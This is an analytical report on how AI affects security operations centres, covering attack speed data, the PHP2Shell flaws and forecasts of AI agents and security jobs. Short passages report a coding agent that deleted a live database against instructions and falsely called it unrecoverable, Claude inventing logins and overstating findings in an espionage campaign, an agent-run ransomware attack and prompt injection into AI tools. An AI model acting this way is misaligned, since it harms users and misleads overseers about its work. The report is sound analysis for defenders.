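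When a SOC's AI wrongly disconnects a server, people complain within minutes, which doesn't happen when it wrongly closes an alert. The SOC therefore learns of containment mistakes quickly, but each one interrupts someone's work.

Of the 70 tickets the companion did not call benign, analysts deleted the recommended action on 34. In at least two of those cases someone had already taken the action, but in most the analysts thought none was needed. This suggests that an AI defender with the same judgment and the power to act would have disrupted users on about half of the 70 tickets. Analysts may sometimes have rejected actions that were needed, but no SOC would tolerate that many interruptions.

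Simple containment has long been automatic, as when Sophos' rules block one command or NCSA's software drops a connection. These actions are narrow and easy to reverse, but disabling an employee's account is neither. Agents make that decision harder because some work under a developer's identity. Cutting off a compromised agent may then also lock out the developer, but keeping the account open lets the attacker stay in.

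Many organizations cannot quickly revoke a hijacked agent's access. In the Palo Alto Networks survey that Riley describes, 60% still needed a person to revoke access for software accounts, and replacing stolen developer credentials or keys took 2.5 days on average. An AI defender that recognizes a hijacked agent in seconds would save little time if the SOC then waits two days for another team to change the keys. Giving agents separate accounts, with keys that the SOC can cancel itself, would shorten that wait without any improvement in the AI.

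## Incident data on the speed of attack and response

How long a SOC can take to handle an alert depends on how fast intruders move. Several companies publish yearly figures on this, drawn from their own investigations, customers or surveys. The figures cover different victims and measure time from different events, so they can differ without contradicting each other.

### Four years of measurements

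*M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports dwell times based on more than 500,000 hours of work by Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time in intrusions by criminal groups. IBM estimates how long organizations take to identify and contain a data breach. Its 2026 report surveyed 602 organizations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Verizon's annual breach report provides patching times and pools data from many contributors, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

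| Measure | Source | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | Mandiant | 16 days | 10 days | 11 days | 14 days |
| Average breakout time | CrowdStrike | 84 minutes | 62 minutes | 48 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Average time to identify and contain a breach | IBM | 277 days | 258 days | 241 days | 247 days |
| Typical time to patch a flaw fully | Verizon | | | 32 days | 43 days |

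The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from earlier editions of the same reports. IBM's years run from March to February and Verizon's from November to October, so the columns match only roughly.

Breakout time has fallen every year, and the fastest case in 2025 took 27 seconds. In the cost model by Casoria and colleagues, a high-severity alert takes an analyst 60 minutes, about twice the average breakout time of 29 minutes, even if somebody opens it at once. The model's AI assistant would cut that only to about 50 minutes. To contain an average intruder before breakout, a SOC has to cut off the machine before the investigation is finished, as NCSA's analyst did, or let software do so. NCSA's first human action came after 207 minutes, about seven times the average breakout time.

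Some criminal groups specialize in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, sometimes a ransomware gang. The median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). In 2022, a SOC that found a routine-looking infection often had a working day to clean it up before the more dangerous group arrived. Now it may have no time, so an L1 analyst can no longer safely leave such an alert until last.

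Dwell time (14 days) is nearly 700 times as long as breakout time (29 minutes) because many intruders move quickly and then stay hidden. Faster triage does not help against an intruder who has raised no alert or whose alert someone has already closed.

### How caseloads distort the numbers

Mandiant sees only the break-ins that clients hire it to investigate, so a change in its caseload can look like a change in attackers' behavior. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to handling more cases in which intruders hid for long periods, often on edge devices such as firewalls, which standard monitoring tools don't cover. Espionage cases can last up to four months, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026).

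Relatively few such cases can raise the median. Suppose an investigator has 100 cases with dwell times spread evenly from 0 to 22 days, for a median of 11. Adding 27 cases that each lasted months raises the median to 14, even though the original intruders were no harder to find.

Ransomware lowers the median dwell time because the gang reveals itself when it demands money, which ends the dwell time without any work by a SOC. This probably explains part of the long decline from 146 days in 2015, a figure from Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's report. In 2025, 52% of victims found the breach themselves, 34% heard about it from an outside organization, and the other 14% probably heard from the attacker.

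CrowdStrike's average has a different problem because it can include only intruders who reached a second machine. Suppose four intruders need 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes to break out, for an average of 37.5 minutes. If SOCs become quick enough to stop anyone who takes over an hour, the slowest intruder drops out of the data and the average falls to about 23 minutes, although no attacker has become faster. Some of the decline since 2022 could therefore reflect better defense, but probably not all of it, since hand-off times have also fallen.

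Organizations in IBM's study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The identification time is 13 times Mandiant's dwell time, largely because it is a mean, and a few breaches that go unnoticed for years raise it. IBM also relies on what people at the breached organizations report. ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) notes that the combined time is six days longer than in 2025. IBM studies about 600 organizations a year, and their breaches vary so widely that chance could easily produce a change of that size.

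IBM also reports that extensive use of AI and automation saved organizations $1.93 million per breach. IBM sells such tools, and organizations that can afford them probably also have more staff and better records, so the figure does not show how much of the saving came from AI.

### More flaws and slower patching

Verizon's 2026 report is the first in its 19 years in which attackers got in more often by exploiting software flaws than by using stolen log-ins. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Tenable sells tools for finding unpatched systems, but Mandiant found almost the same share, 32%, in its independent caseload.

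The typical organization had about 50% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier, and the time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit. (CIS calls the 43 days a mean, while Tenable describes the 11-day increase as a change in the median.)

The number of flaws open at any moment is roughly the number that arrive each day times the days each stays open. With 50% more arriving and each staying open 34% longer, an organization has about twice as many unpatched critical flaws as it had a year earlier, though it may also be fixing more each month. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) describes organizations patching more and still falling behind.

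Attackers increasingly exploit flaws before a patch is available. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch or public disclosure, and CrowdStrike counted 42% more flaws exploited before disclosure than a year earlier. Mandiant's average covers only flaws that were exploited, and a few that attackers used secretly for months can shift it to well before the patch or disclosure date. Still, if attackers exploit a flaw seven days before its patch and an organization takes 43 days to apply that patch, the organization is exposed for about 50 days, and faster patching can shorten only the last 43. No patch is available during the first week, so the SOC has to detect the intruder.

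AI may not be the main cause of these changes. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to organizations falling further behind on patching than to attackers using AI, though they expect new models to make the problem worse. Their data end in October 2025, before the large AI scans of 2026.

### Attacks largely run by AI

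In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also invented some login details and overstated what it had found, so the attackers had to check its results, which slows attackers as well as defenders.

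Anthropic noticed the campaign through activity on its own service and spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts and warning the targets. An AI company can do this only for models it runs itself. If the attackers had run an open model on their own computers, the targets and their security suppliers would have had to detect the campaign themselves.

The security vendor Sysdig documented a ransomware operation in late June 2026 in which an AI agent broke in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, moved to another system and encrypted 1,342 configuration items, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026). When a login failed, the agent worked out why in 31 seconds. In the SANS staffing calculation, an analyst needs ten minutes for an average alert.

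UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* reports that Sysdig clarified that a human operator was involved in the attack, after early coverage described it as having no human at the keyboard. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) reports that the agent did not carry out every step. The agent did make the attack simpler and faster for the person behind it, which is close to what Murphy and Stone expected AI to do.

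The agent never saved the decryption key, so even a victim who paid could not have decrypted the data. Victims would have to restore from backups or rebuild, which takes much more work than disconnecting a machine. Attackers whose agents make such mistakes may do more damage than they intend, leaving others to repair it. But the agent also wrote out its reasons for choosing targets as it went, and such notes could save investigators time.

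These two cases both come from companies that sell AI or security products, and neither includes the number of hours victims spent responding.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024, an outside audit found one of the two flaws now known as PHP2Shell, but no fix followed. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) summarizes the explanation given by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. Every possible fix risked breaking existing software or creating a new way to crash servers. Nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a break-in, and the few developers who understood that part of the code had other work. Attempts at a fix stalled and restarted over months.

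On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported two PHP flaws, for which it had working exploits that could run code on a server without logging in. Calif had found the flaws through an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models, according to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found them too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-finding, this kind of overlap favors defenders, but only once they have fixed what they found.

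The foundation made the fix its top priority and gave it in advance to large web hosts and software distributors. The secrecy failed in the last few days before the public release. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on October 17. Rumors reached social media two days later, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the company's decoys received their first exploit-like request about 16 hours before the patch. According to the foundation, Chainguard, a distributor, then released software containing the fix early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. The foundation published the patches on October 21, a day earlier than planned.

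Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. Japanese banks also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) By October 22, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked.

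SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of October 26, decoys and sensors run by a lab in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, and 171 of those addresses were sending attack code. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had captured 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers set up to be easy to exploit. Nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organization, and Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim of one on a European government agency.

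That changed two days later, when *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls, which led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. This is serious but far from mass exploitation. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) carries a headline in which the exploit "ravages servers", which overstates what investigators had confirmed.

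The wave of attacks never came, plausibly because the flaws were hard to exploit, large hosts had the patch early, and many sites were offline at the most dangerous moment. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the difficulty and the advance patching, and judges that the secrecy largely held. Krazit thinks the process broke down at the critical moment. Both descriptions are fair, since the preparation protected many large hosts but the leak left everyone else less time to prepare.

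Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. On October 21, site operators knew that exploit details were circulating and that attackers could study the fix, so taking a site down for a few hours was a reasonable precaution, even if it turned out to be unnecessary for most sites. The danger has not passed, because Trail of Bits has an unreleased exploit that its chief executive describes as working against standard server configurations under load.

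### Where people set the pace

| Stage | Time | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the 2024 audit | About two years without a fix | A few developers had to agree on a trade-off |
| Producing and distributing a fix after Calif's report | 71 days | Expert work, testing and coordination |
| Attackers' first known attempt | Four days before the patch | A leak, theft or independent discovery |
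| Installing the patch | Still under way | Server operators, and the age of their software |

AI made it easy to find the flaws and prove they were dangerous, but people still set the pace at every stage of the repair. A shortage of hours was only part of the reason for the two-year delay. The developers also feared choosing the wrong fix, and more staff would have helped only if somebody had the authority to decide. The foundation's changes are meant to bring such stuck decisions to its leaders sooner. In *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the foundation also asks companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

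Whittaker says bug reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. A grant pays for a full-time leader of the foundation's new ecosystem security team for six months, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. The same imbalance is closing some programs that invite reports of flaws. CIS cites the programs of HackerOne and curl, a widely used download tool.

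Installing the fix is a bigger job than writing it. The malware analysis service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, according to Greig. Only 85,000 (1.7%) were running the newest release available just before the emergency, and at least 758,000 were running versions the PHP project no longer supports. The official patches cover only version 8.2 and later. OffSeq lists source code fixes for some older versions, but these have to be built and installed.

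Operators often cannot simply replace an old version, because their websites may depend on features that newer versions removed. If moving each of those 758,000 addresses to a supported version took one working day, the total would be about 3,000 person-years. The assumption is crude, because one machine can serve many sites and several addresses can lead to one machine. A large host can also patch thousands of servers with one command. Most of the remaining labor therefore falls on small operators with old software, the trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone worry about. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch.

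The SOC also has work to do after a server is patched. Attack attempts began on October 17, so a server patched on October 21 could already have had an intruder on it. *After Black October* (Lojo, 2026) advises teams to verify their patches, investigate earlier attack attempts and check configurations. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same route, so some teams had to start again after a month.

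AI could take over part of this work. An AI defender is well suited to searching four days of logs for a known pattern, and a coding agent could test whether a website still works on a newer version. The PHP case provides no evidence that AI did this at any scale. It does show that the response was limited by the availability of people who could decide on, test and take responsibility for a change to software that others depend on.

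### Incidents through an organization's own agents

CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organizations in 2025. This is the best available count of hijacked tools, but it has no denominator. If 9,000 of the organizations CrowdStrike watches were using such tools, about 1% had an incident, and if 900 were, about 10% did. The count also does not show how many incidents caused serious damage.

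In IBM's 2025 edition, 13% of the 600 breached organizations surveyed (about 78) reported a breach involving their own AI models or applications. The share among all organizations must be lower, because the survey covered only breached ones. An AI application is also often a simple chatbot rather than an agent.

Two well-documented cases from 2025 show how different these incidents can be:

- In July, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing it, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable, but restoring an earlier copy worked.
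- In August, intruders stole the access keys of Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer databases in Salesforce. Google's investigators estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organizations.

No outsider attacked the Replit agent. In the Drift case, thieves stole the agent's credentials, much as they might have stolen an employee's password, and did not need to trick an AI model. The Drift theft affected far more organizations than the Replit incident because one supplier held credentials for all of them. A SOC at any one of these organizations would have seen an approved application reading data it had permission to read, which is very hard to catch by triage.

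The true number of such incidents is probably higher than these counts. When logs record an agent's activity under a developer's identity, an investigator could easily attribute the agent's actions to a stolen employee account. Software that labels agents' activity would raise the count even if the number of incidents stayed the same, so a sharp increase over the next year or two could reflect better records rather than more incidents.

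### More attacks, faster attacks or more successful ones

Attacks have become faster. Breakout times, hand-off times between criminal groups and the time before exploitation have all shortened. Each measure is biased, but the biases differ enough that they are unlikely to explain all three declines. Faster attacks hurt defenders most in the first half hour, when they depend on someone being free to investigate.

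The evidence that attacks have become more numerous is weaker. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by groups that use AI, but this number can rise while total attacks stay the same if more groups adopt AI each year. IBM's 56% increase in AI-driven attacks has a similar flaw. Alston & Bird puts these at about a quarter of malicious attacks, which implies a share of about 16% a year earlier. In a survey of breached organizations, that rise shows that attackers use AI more often or that victims recognize it more often.

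Verizon's count of confirmed breaches rose from about 12,000 in its 2025 report to more than 22,000 in its 2026 report, while security incidents rose from about 22,000 to 31,000. The share of incidents that were confirmed breaches therefore rose from 55% to 71%. These figures don't show that attackers succeeded more often, because Verizon's contributors change from year to year, and one new contributor that reports only confirmed breaches would raise both the breach count and the share.

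The incident record does not show whether attacks succeed more often, which is the question that matters most for the offense-defense balance. Calculating a success rate requires a count of attempts, which almost nobody can supply. Several organizations did count attempts in the PHP case. They recorded millions, and very few break-ins were confirmed, but the flaws were unusually hard to exploit and defenders had more than two months' warning.

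The incident data so far show that attackers have gained speed relative to defenders and that the backlog of repairs is growing, which could lead to more successful attacks on organizations that patch slowly. None of the published figures separate slow patchers from fast ones. Cyber insurers could do so because they know how many firms they cover and which ones make claims, and many ask about patching before selling a policy.

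## Forecasts of agent numbers, security jobs and automation

Organizations plan budgets and hiring around what they expect to happen, but incident data only describe past attacks. The available forecasts come from research firms that sell advice, a government statistics office and national security agencies. Few of the commercial forecasts include a description of their method.

### Agents per organization

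In April 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that the average Global Fortune 500 company would use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner sells advice to technology buyers and suppliers, and its announcement points clients to its reports on managing agents. The announcement includes no forecasting method or definition of an agent.

Gartner's forecast of a rise from fewer than 15 agents to 150,000 in three years implies that agent numbers multiply by about 22 every year. BeyondTrust's customer records show them multiplying by 5.7 in a year. At that rate, 15 agents would become about 2,700 in three years. Gartner's two figures probably count different things. Fewer than 15 is close to what managers report in surveys, while 150,000 is closer to what a software scan might find. CrowdStrike found 18,000 agents at one large company in August 2026, and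 that number would have to multiply by about 2.5 a year to reach 150,000 by the end of 2028. Gartner's 2028 figure is therefore more believable than the growth rate its forecast implies.

Other forecasts use different units. In July, Gartner (2026) predicted that agents would outnumber human salespeople ten to one by 2028, and that fewer than 40% of sellers would say agents had made them more productive. A company with 150,000 employees would have 1.5 million agents if that ratio applied to its whole workforce, ten times the April forecast. A year earlier, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. IDC, another research firm, expects 45% of organizations to run agents at scale by 2030, according to CSO Online's *4 ways to prepare your SOC for agentic AI* (2026). These last two forecasts are shares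 of applications and organizations, which can't be converted into a number of agents.

### Security jobs to 2035

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sells no security products and publishes its method. Its *Information Security Analysts*, updated in August 2026, projects that US jobs in this occupation will grow 21%, from 192,900 in 2025 to 233,400 in 2035. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) gives 3.5% for all jobs. The Bureau also expects about 14,100 openings for security analysts each year, or 141,000 over the decade. Only about 40,600 of these are additional jobs, so roughly 70% of openings would replace people who leave.

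According to O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends*, the previous edition projected faster growth of 29%, from 182,800 jobs in 2024 to 234,900 in 2034. Employment rose by about 10,100 between the two editions' starting years, so part of the growth in the older projection has already happened. The lower percentage in the new edition therefore does not necessarily mean that the Bureau now expects AI to take more of the work.

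The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the Bureau's projections assume productivity and technology will advance about as they have in the past. Staff adjust for AI conservatively, when the evidence is convincing. The Bureau describes the results as what would happen under these assumptions, not as a forecast. If AI defenders make analysts several times more productive within a few years, the assumption that productivity will grow at about its past rate will be wrong for this work.

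The occupation is also much broader than SOC work. It includes people who maintain firewalls, write security standards and plan for disasters, so total employment could reach 233,400 even if L1 triage jobs disappeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* gives new ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI, but it warns that a high rating is not a forecast of job losses. Three of its five sources also assume AI no more capable than that of mid-2023.

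Gartner expects security teams to grow too, but gives no figure. At its June security conference, Gartner (2026) argued that headcount must increase despite productivity gains, because AI adds complexity, threats and regulation. It also expects the mix of jobs to change. Gartner's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC*, which the vendor Strike48 distributes, predicts that security operations will have 50% more engineers than analysts by 2028, or six engineers for every four analysts.

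### Automation and its side effects

Gartner has also published most of the best-known forecasts about automating the SOC:

| Forecast | Due | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of large SOCs pilot AI agents, but only 15% improve measurably without structured evaluation | 2028 | Whether the 15% is a share of all large SOCs or of those running pilots |
| One-third of senior roles are vacant | 2028 | The vacancy rate today |
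| Half of incident response effort goes to custom-built AI applications | 2028 | The share today, and total effort |
| Over half of successful attacks on AI agents exploit access control, through malicious instructions | 2029 | The number of attacks |
| 75% of SOC teams lose basic analysis skills | 2030 | A measure of those skills |

Gartner's (2026) March forecast about incident response gives a share of the work, which is a poor guide to how much labor teams will need. Suppose AI applications take up 10% of a team's response hours today. If other incidents need the same hours as before, a 50% share means that total hours rise by 80%. If total hours stay fixed, the team has to handle its other incidents in 44% fewer hours. Gartner's figure is consistent with both cases, but the first requires many more people.

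daily.dev's *How to Evaluate AI SOC Agents* summarizes Gartner's forecast about pilots. If the 15% applies to the SOCs running pilots, only about one large SOC in ten would see a measurable improvement by 2028. That is a much more modest prediction than 70% adoption suggests. It also fits the results of the cost model, in which a SOC that buys an AI assistant can easily lose money.

The skills forecast comes from the same June conference. According to The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous*, the reasoning is that business leaders will push automation to cut costs, and analysts will lose basic skills as a result. This is plausible, but almost any SOC could report some erosion by 2030, and no one could disprove such a report without a baseline. A SOC could create one by having its analysts solve a set of old cases without AI every year.

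The forecast of senior vacancies by 2028 may be too early if it depends on today's cuts to junior jobs. In *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, D'Hoinne and Shoard describe AI reducing junior roles while SOCs rely more on senior analysts. But L3 jobs require years of experience, so the people who could fill them in 2028 are already in the field. Any shortage by then would have other causes, such as pay, workload or earlier hiring decisions.

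D'Hoinne and Shoard also consider full automation impossible, partly because it would require flawless accuracy. That standard is too strict, since analysts without AI missed about a fifth of the malicious emails in Microsoft's phishing trial. A SOC deciding whether to automate a task needs to know whether the AI does better than its own staff, including on alerts the staff never get to.

### What security agencies expect

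In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. It gave only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defense by 2027. The NCSC uses classified intelligence as well as public sources, and it assigns a probability range to each term it uses for likelihood, with "almost certain" meaning at least 95%. The predicted divide is close to Murphy and Stone's argument about trailing-edge organizations.

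The NCSC considered fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. This forecast has held so far, but only narrowly, because AI did most of the work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed six months after the forecast.

Official warnings have since become more urgent. In June 2026 the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, wrote that AI would transform attack and defense, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They gave no probability, measurable event or end date, so nobody can check later whether the forecast was accurate. The agencies sell nothing, but they want executives to act, and a missed attack would embarrass them more than a false alarm. They advise organizations to expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access, rehearse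 for incidents and use AI in defense. Most of these steps reduce the work that reaches a SOC, although they take other staff's time.

In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials pointed to the surge in flaws that suppliers are finding, including more than a thousand fixed in the Linux kernel in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, so the evidence shows growing opportunities for attackers, while an increase in break-ins is still a prediction.

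The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* from RUSI, a UK defense think tank. On the agency's scale, "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance. Because these flaws are already known, whether this happens depends on how quickly operators replace or isolate old equipment as well as on AI.

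### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions that software would take over entry-level analysts' work predate today's AI agents. In October 2018 Haiyan Song, an executive at the security software company Splunk, predicted that 90% of L1 (entry-level) work would be automated by 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Automation will take huge bite off security officer’s plate by 2020* (2018). Splunk had bought an automation company that year, and SiliconANGLE's video arm was a paid media partner of the Splunk event where Song spoke.

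The forecast did not come true on time. SiliconANGLE's *Splunk leverages automation in security solutions, integrates vendors* (2020) reports that in March 2020 Oliver Friedrichs, also speaking for Splunk, said an analyst typically took between 10 minutes and 11 hours to triage one event. That August, a Splunk sales engineer was advising customers to balance L1 staff with automation (Mano, 2020, *Make your SOC work smarter, not harder*).

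Song's prediction was about work, however, and automating work does not always reduce jobs. NCSA's automatic blocking, for example, still left analysts with more alerts than they could read. The failure is also weak evidence about today's AI defenders, because automation in 2018 mostly ran fixed playbooks, while an AI agent can investigate an alert that no playbook covers.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics made the opposite mistake and projected too few jobs. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Information Security Analysts* records its forecast of 28,400 new jobs between 2016 and 2026, on top of an existing 100,000. By 2025 employment had reached 192,900, about 50% above the level projected for 2026. The Bureau changed its occupation codes in between, so reclassification may explain part of the difference. Both forecasts underestimated how much human labor security would need.

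Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

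The one direct result for security comes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which compared predictions for 2025 with results on several tests. The median forecast was close on most of them but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Kassianik and colleagues used.

Some forecasters expected too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Todd's prediction of AI company revenue may also prove too high.

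Todd's results are a good reason to expect attackers and AI defenders to gain skills earlier than cautious forecasts suggest. They don't show which side will benefit more, because both can use the same models. They also don't show that security jobs will disappear sooner. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. None of the predictions Todd scored concerned SOC work.

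### Why the forecasts cannot be added together

A planner might be tempted to take Gartner's agent numbers, subtract the work that AI will automate, and compare the result with the Bureau's projected workforce. The forecasts do not fit together that way, because they describe different parts of the same calculation:

analyst hours = agents × alerts per agent × share of alerts that reach a person × hours per alert

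Gartner forecasts the first term, and nobody seems to forecast the second. Gartner's automation forecasts are relevant to the last two terms but don't give values for them. The Bureau projects employment in a broader occupation, largely from past trends.

A company with 150,000 agents would get about 1,667 alerts a day if each agent caused one alert every 90 days. Both this alert rate and the 20 minutes of work per alert are assumptions. The 20 minutes is the average in Casoria and colleagues' model. Staff numbers assume a 40-hour week without holidays.

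| What happens to the alerts | Share that reach a person | Hours a day | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every alert | 100% | 556 | 97 |
| Automated tools filter them as in the cost model | 20.8% | 116 | 20 |
| An AI defender also closes most of the rest, at the rate in the test by Tsegai and colleagues | 3.8% | 21 | 4 |

The same forecast of agent numbers is consistent with hiring about 100 people or four. The number of alerts per agent affects the hiring estimate just as much, but a company can already measure and lower that rate.

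Automation and job growth can also happen together, because many SOCs have a backlog. In the survey Crogl sponsored, organizations investigated 37% of their alerts. A SOC at that level could become 2.7 times as productive and still need all its analysts if it investigated every alert. Whether it keeps them depends on whether its managers think the remaining alerts are worth investigating.

Which forecast proves right depends on the share of alerts that a person has to review. If that share falls slowly, agent growth will require many more analysts than the Bureau projects. If it falls close to zero, Song's prediction about L1 work will come true several years late. How far a SOC can safely lower the share depends on how many alerts its AI defender can close without human review before it misses too many attacks.

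The share would also have to keep falling. Moving from 20.8% to 3.8% cuts the work by about 82%. If alerts per agent stay the same, a 2.5-fold annual increase in agents would cancel that reduction in less than two years, and growth at the rate BeyondTrust measured would cancel it in about one. Alerts per agent may well fall, since thousands of copies of the same coding assistant behave alike and one well-chosen exception can cover them all.
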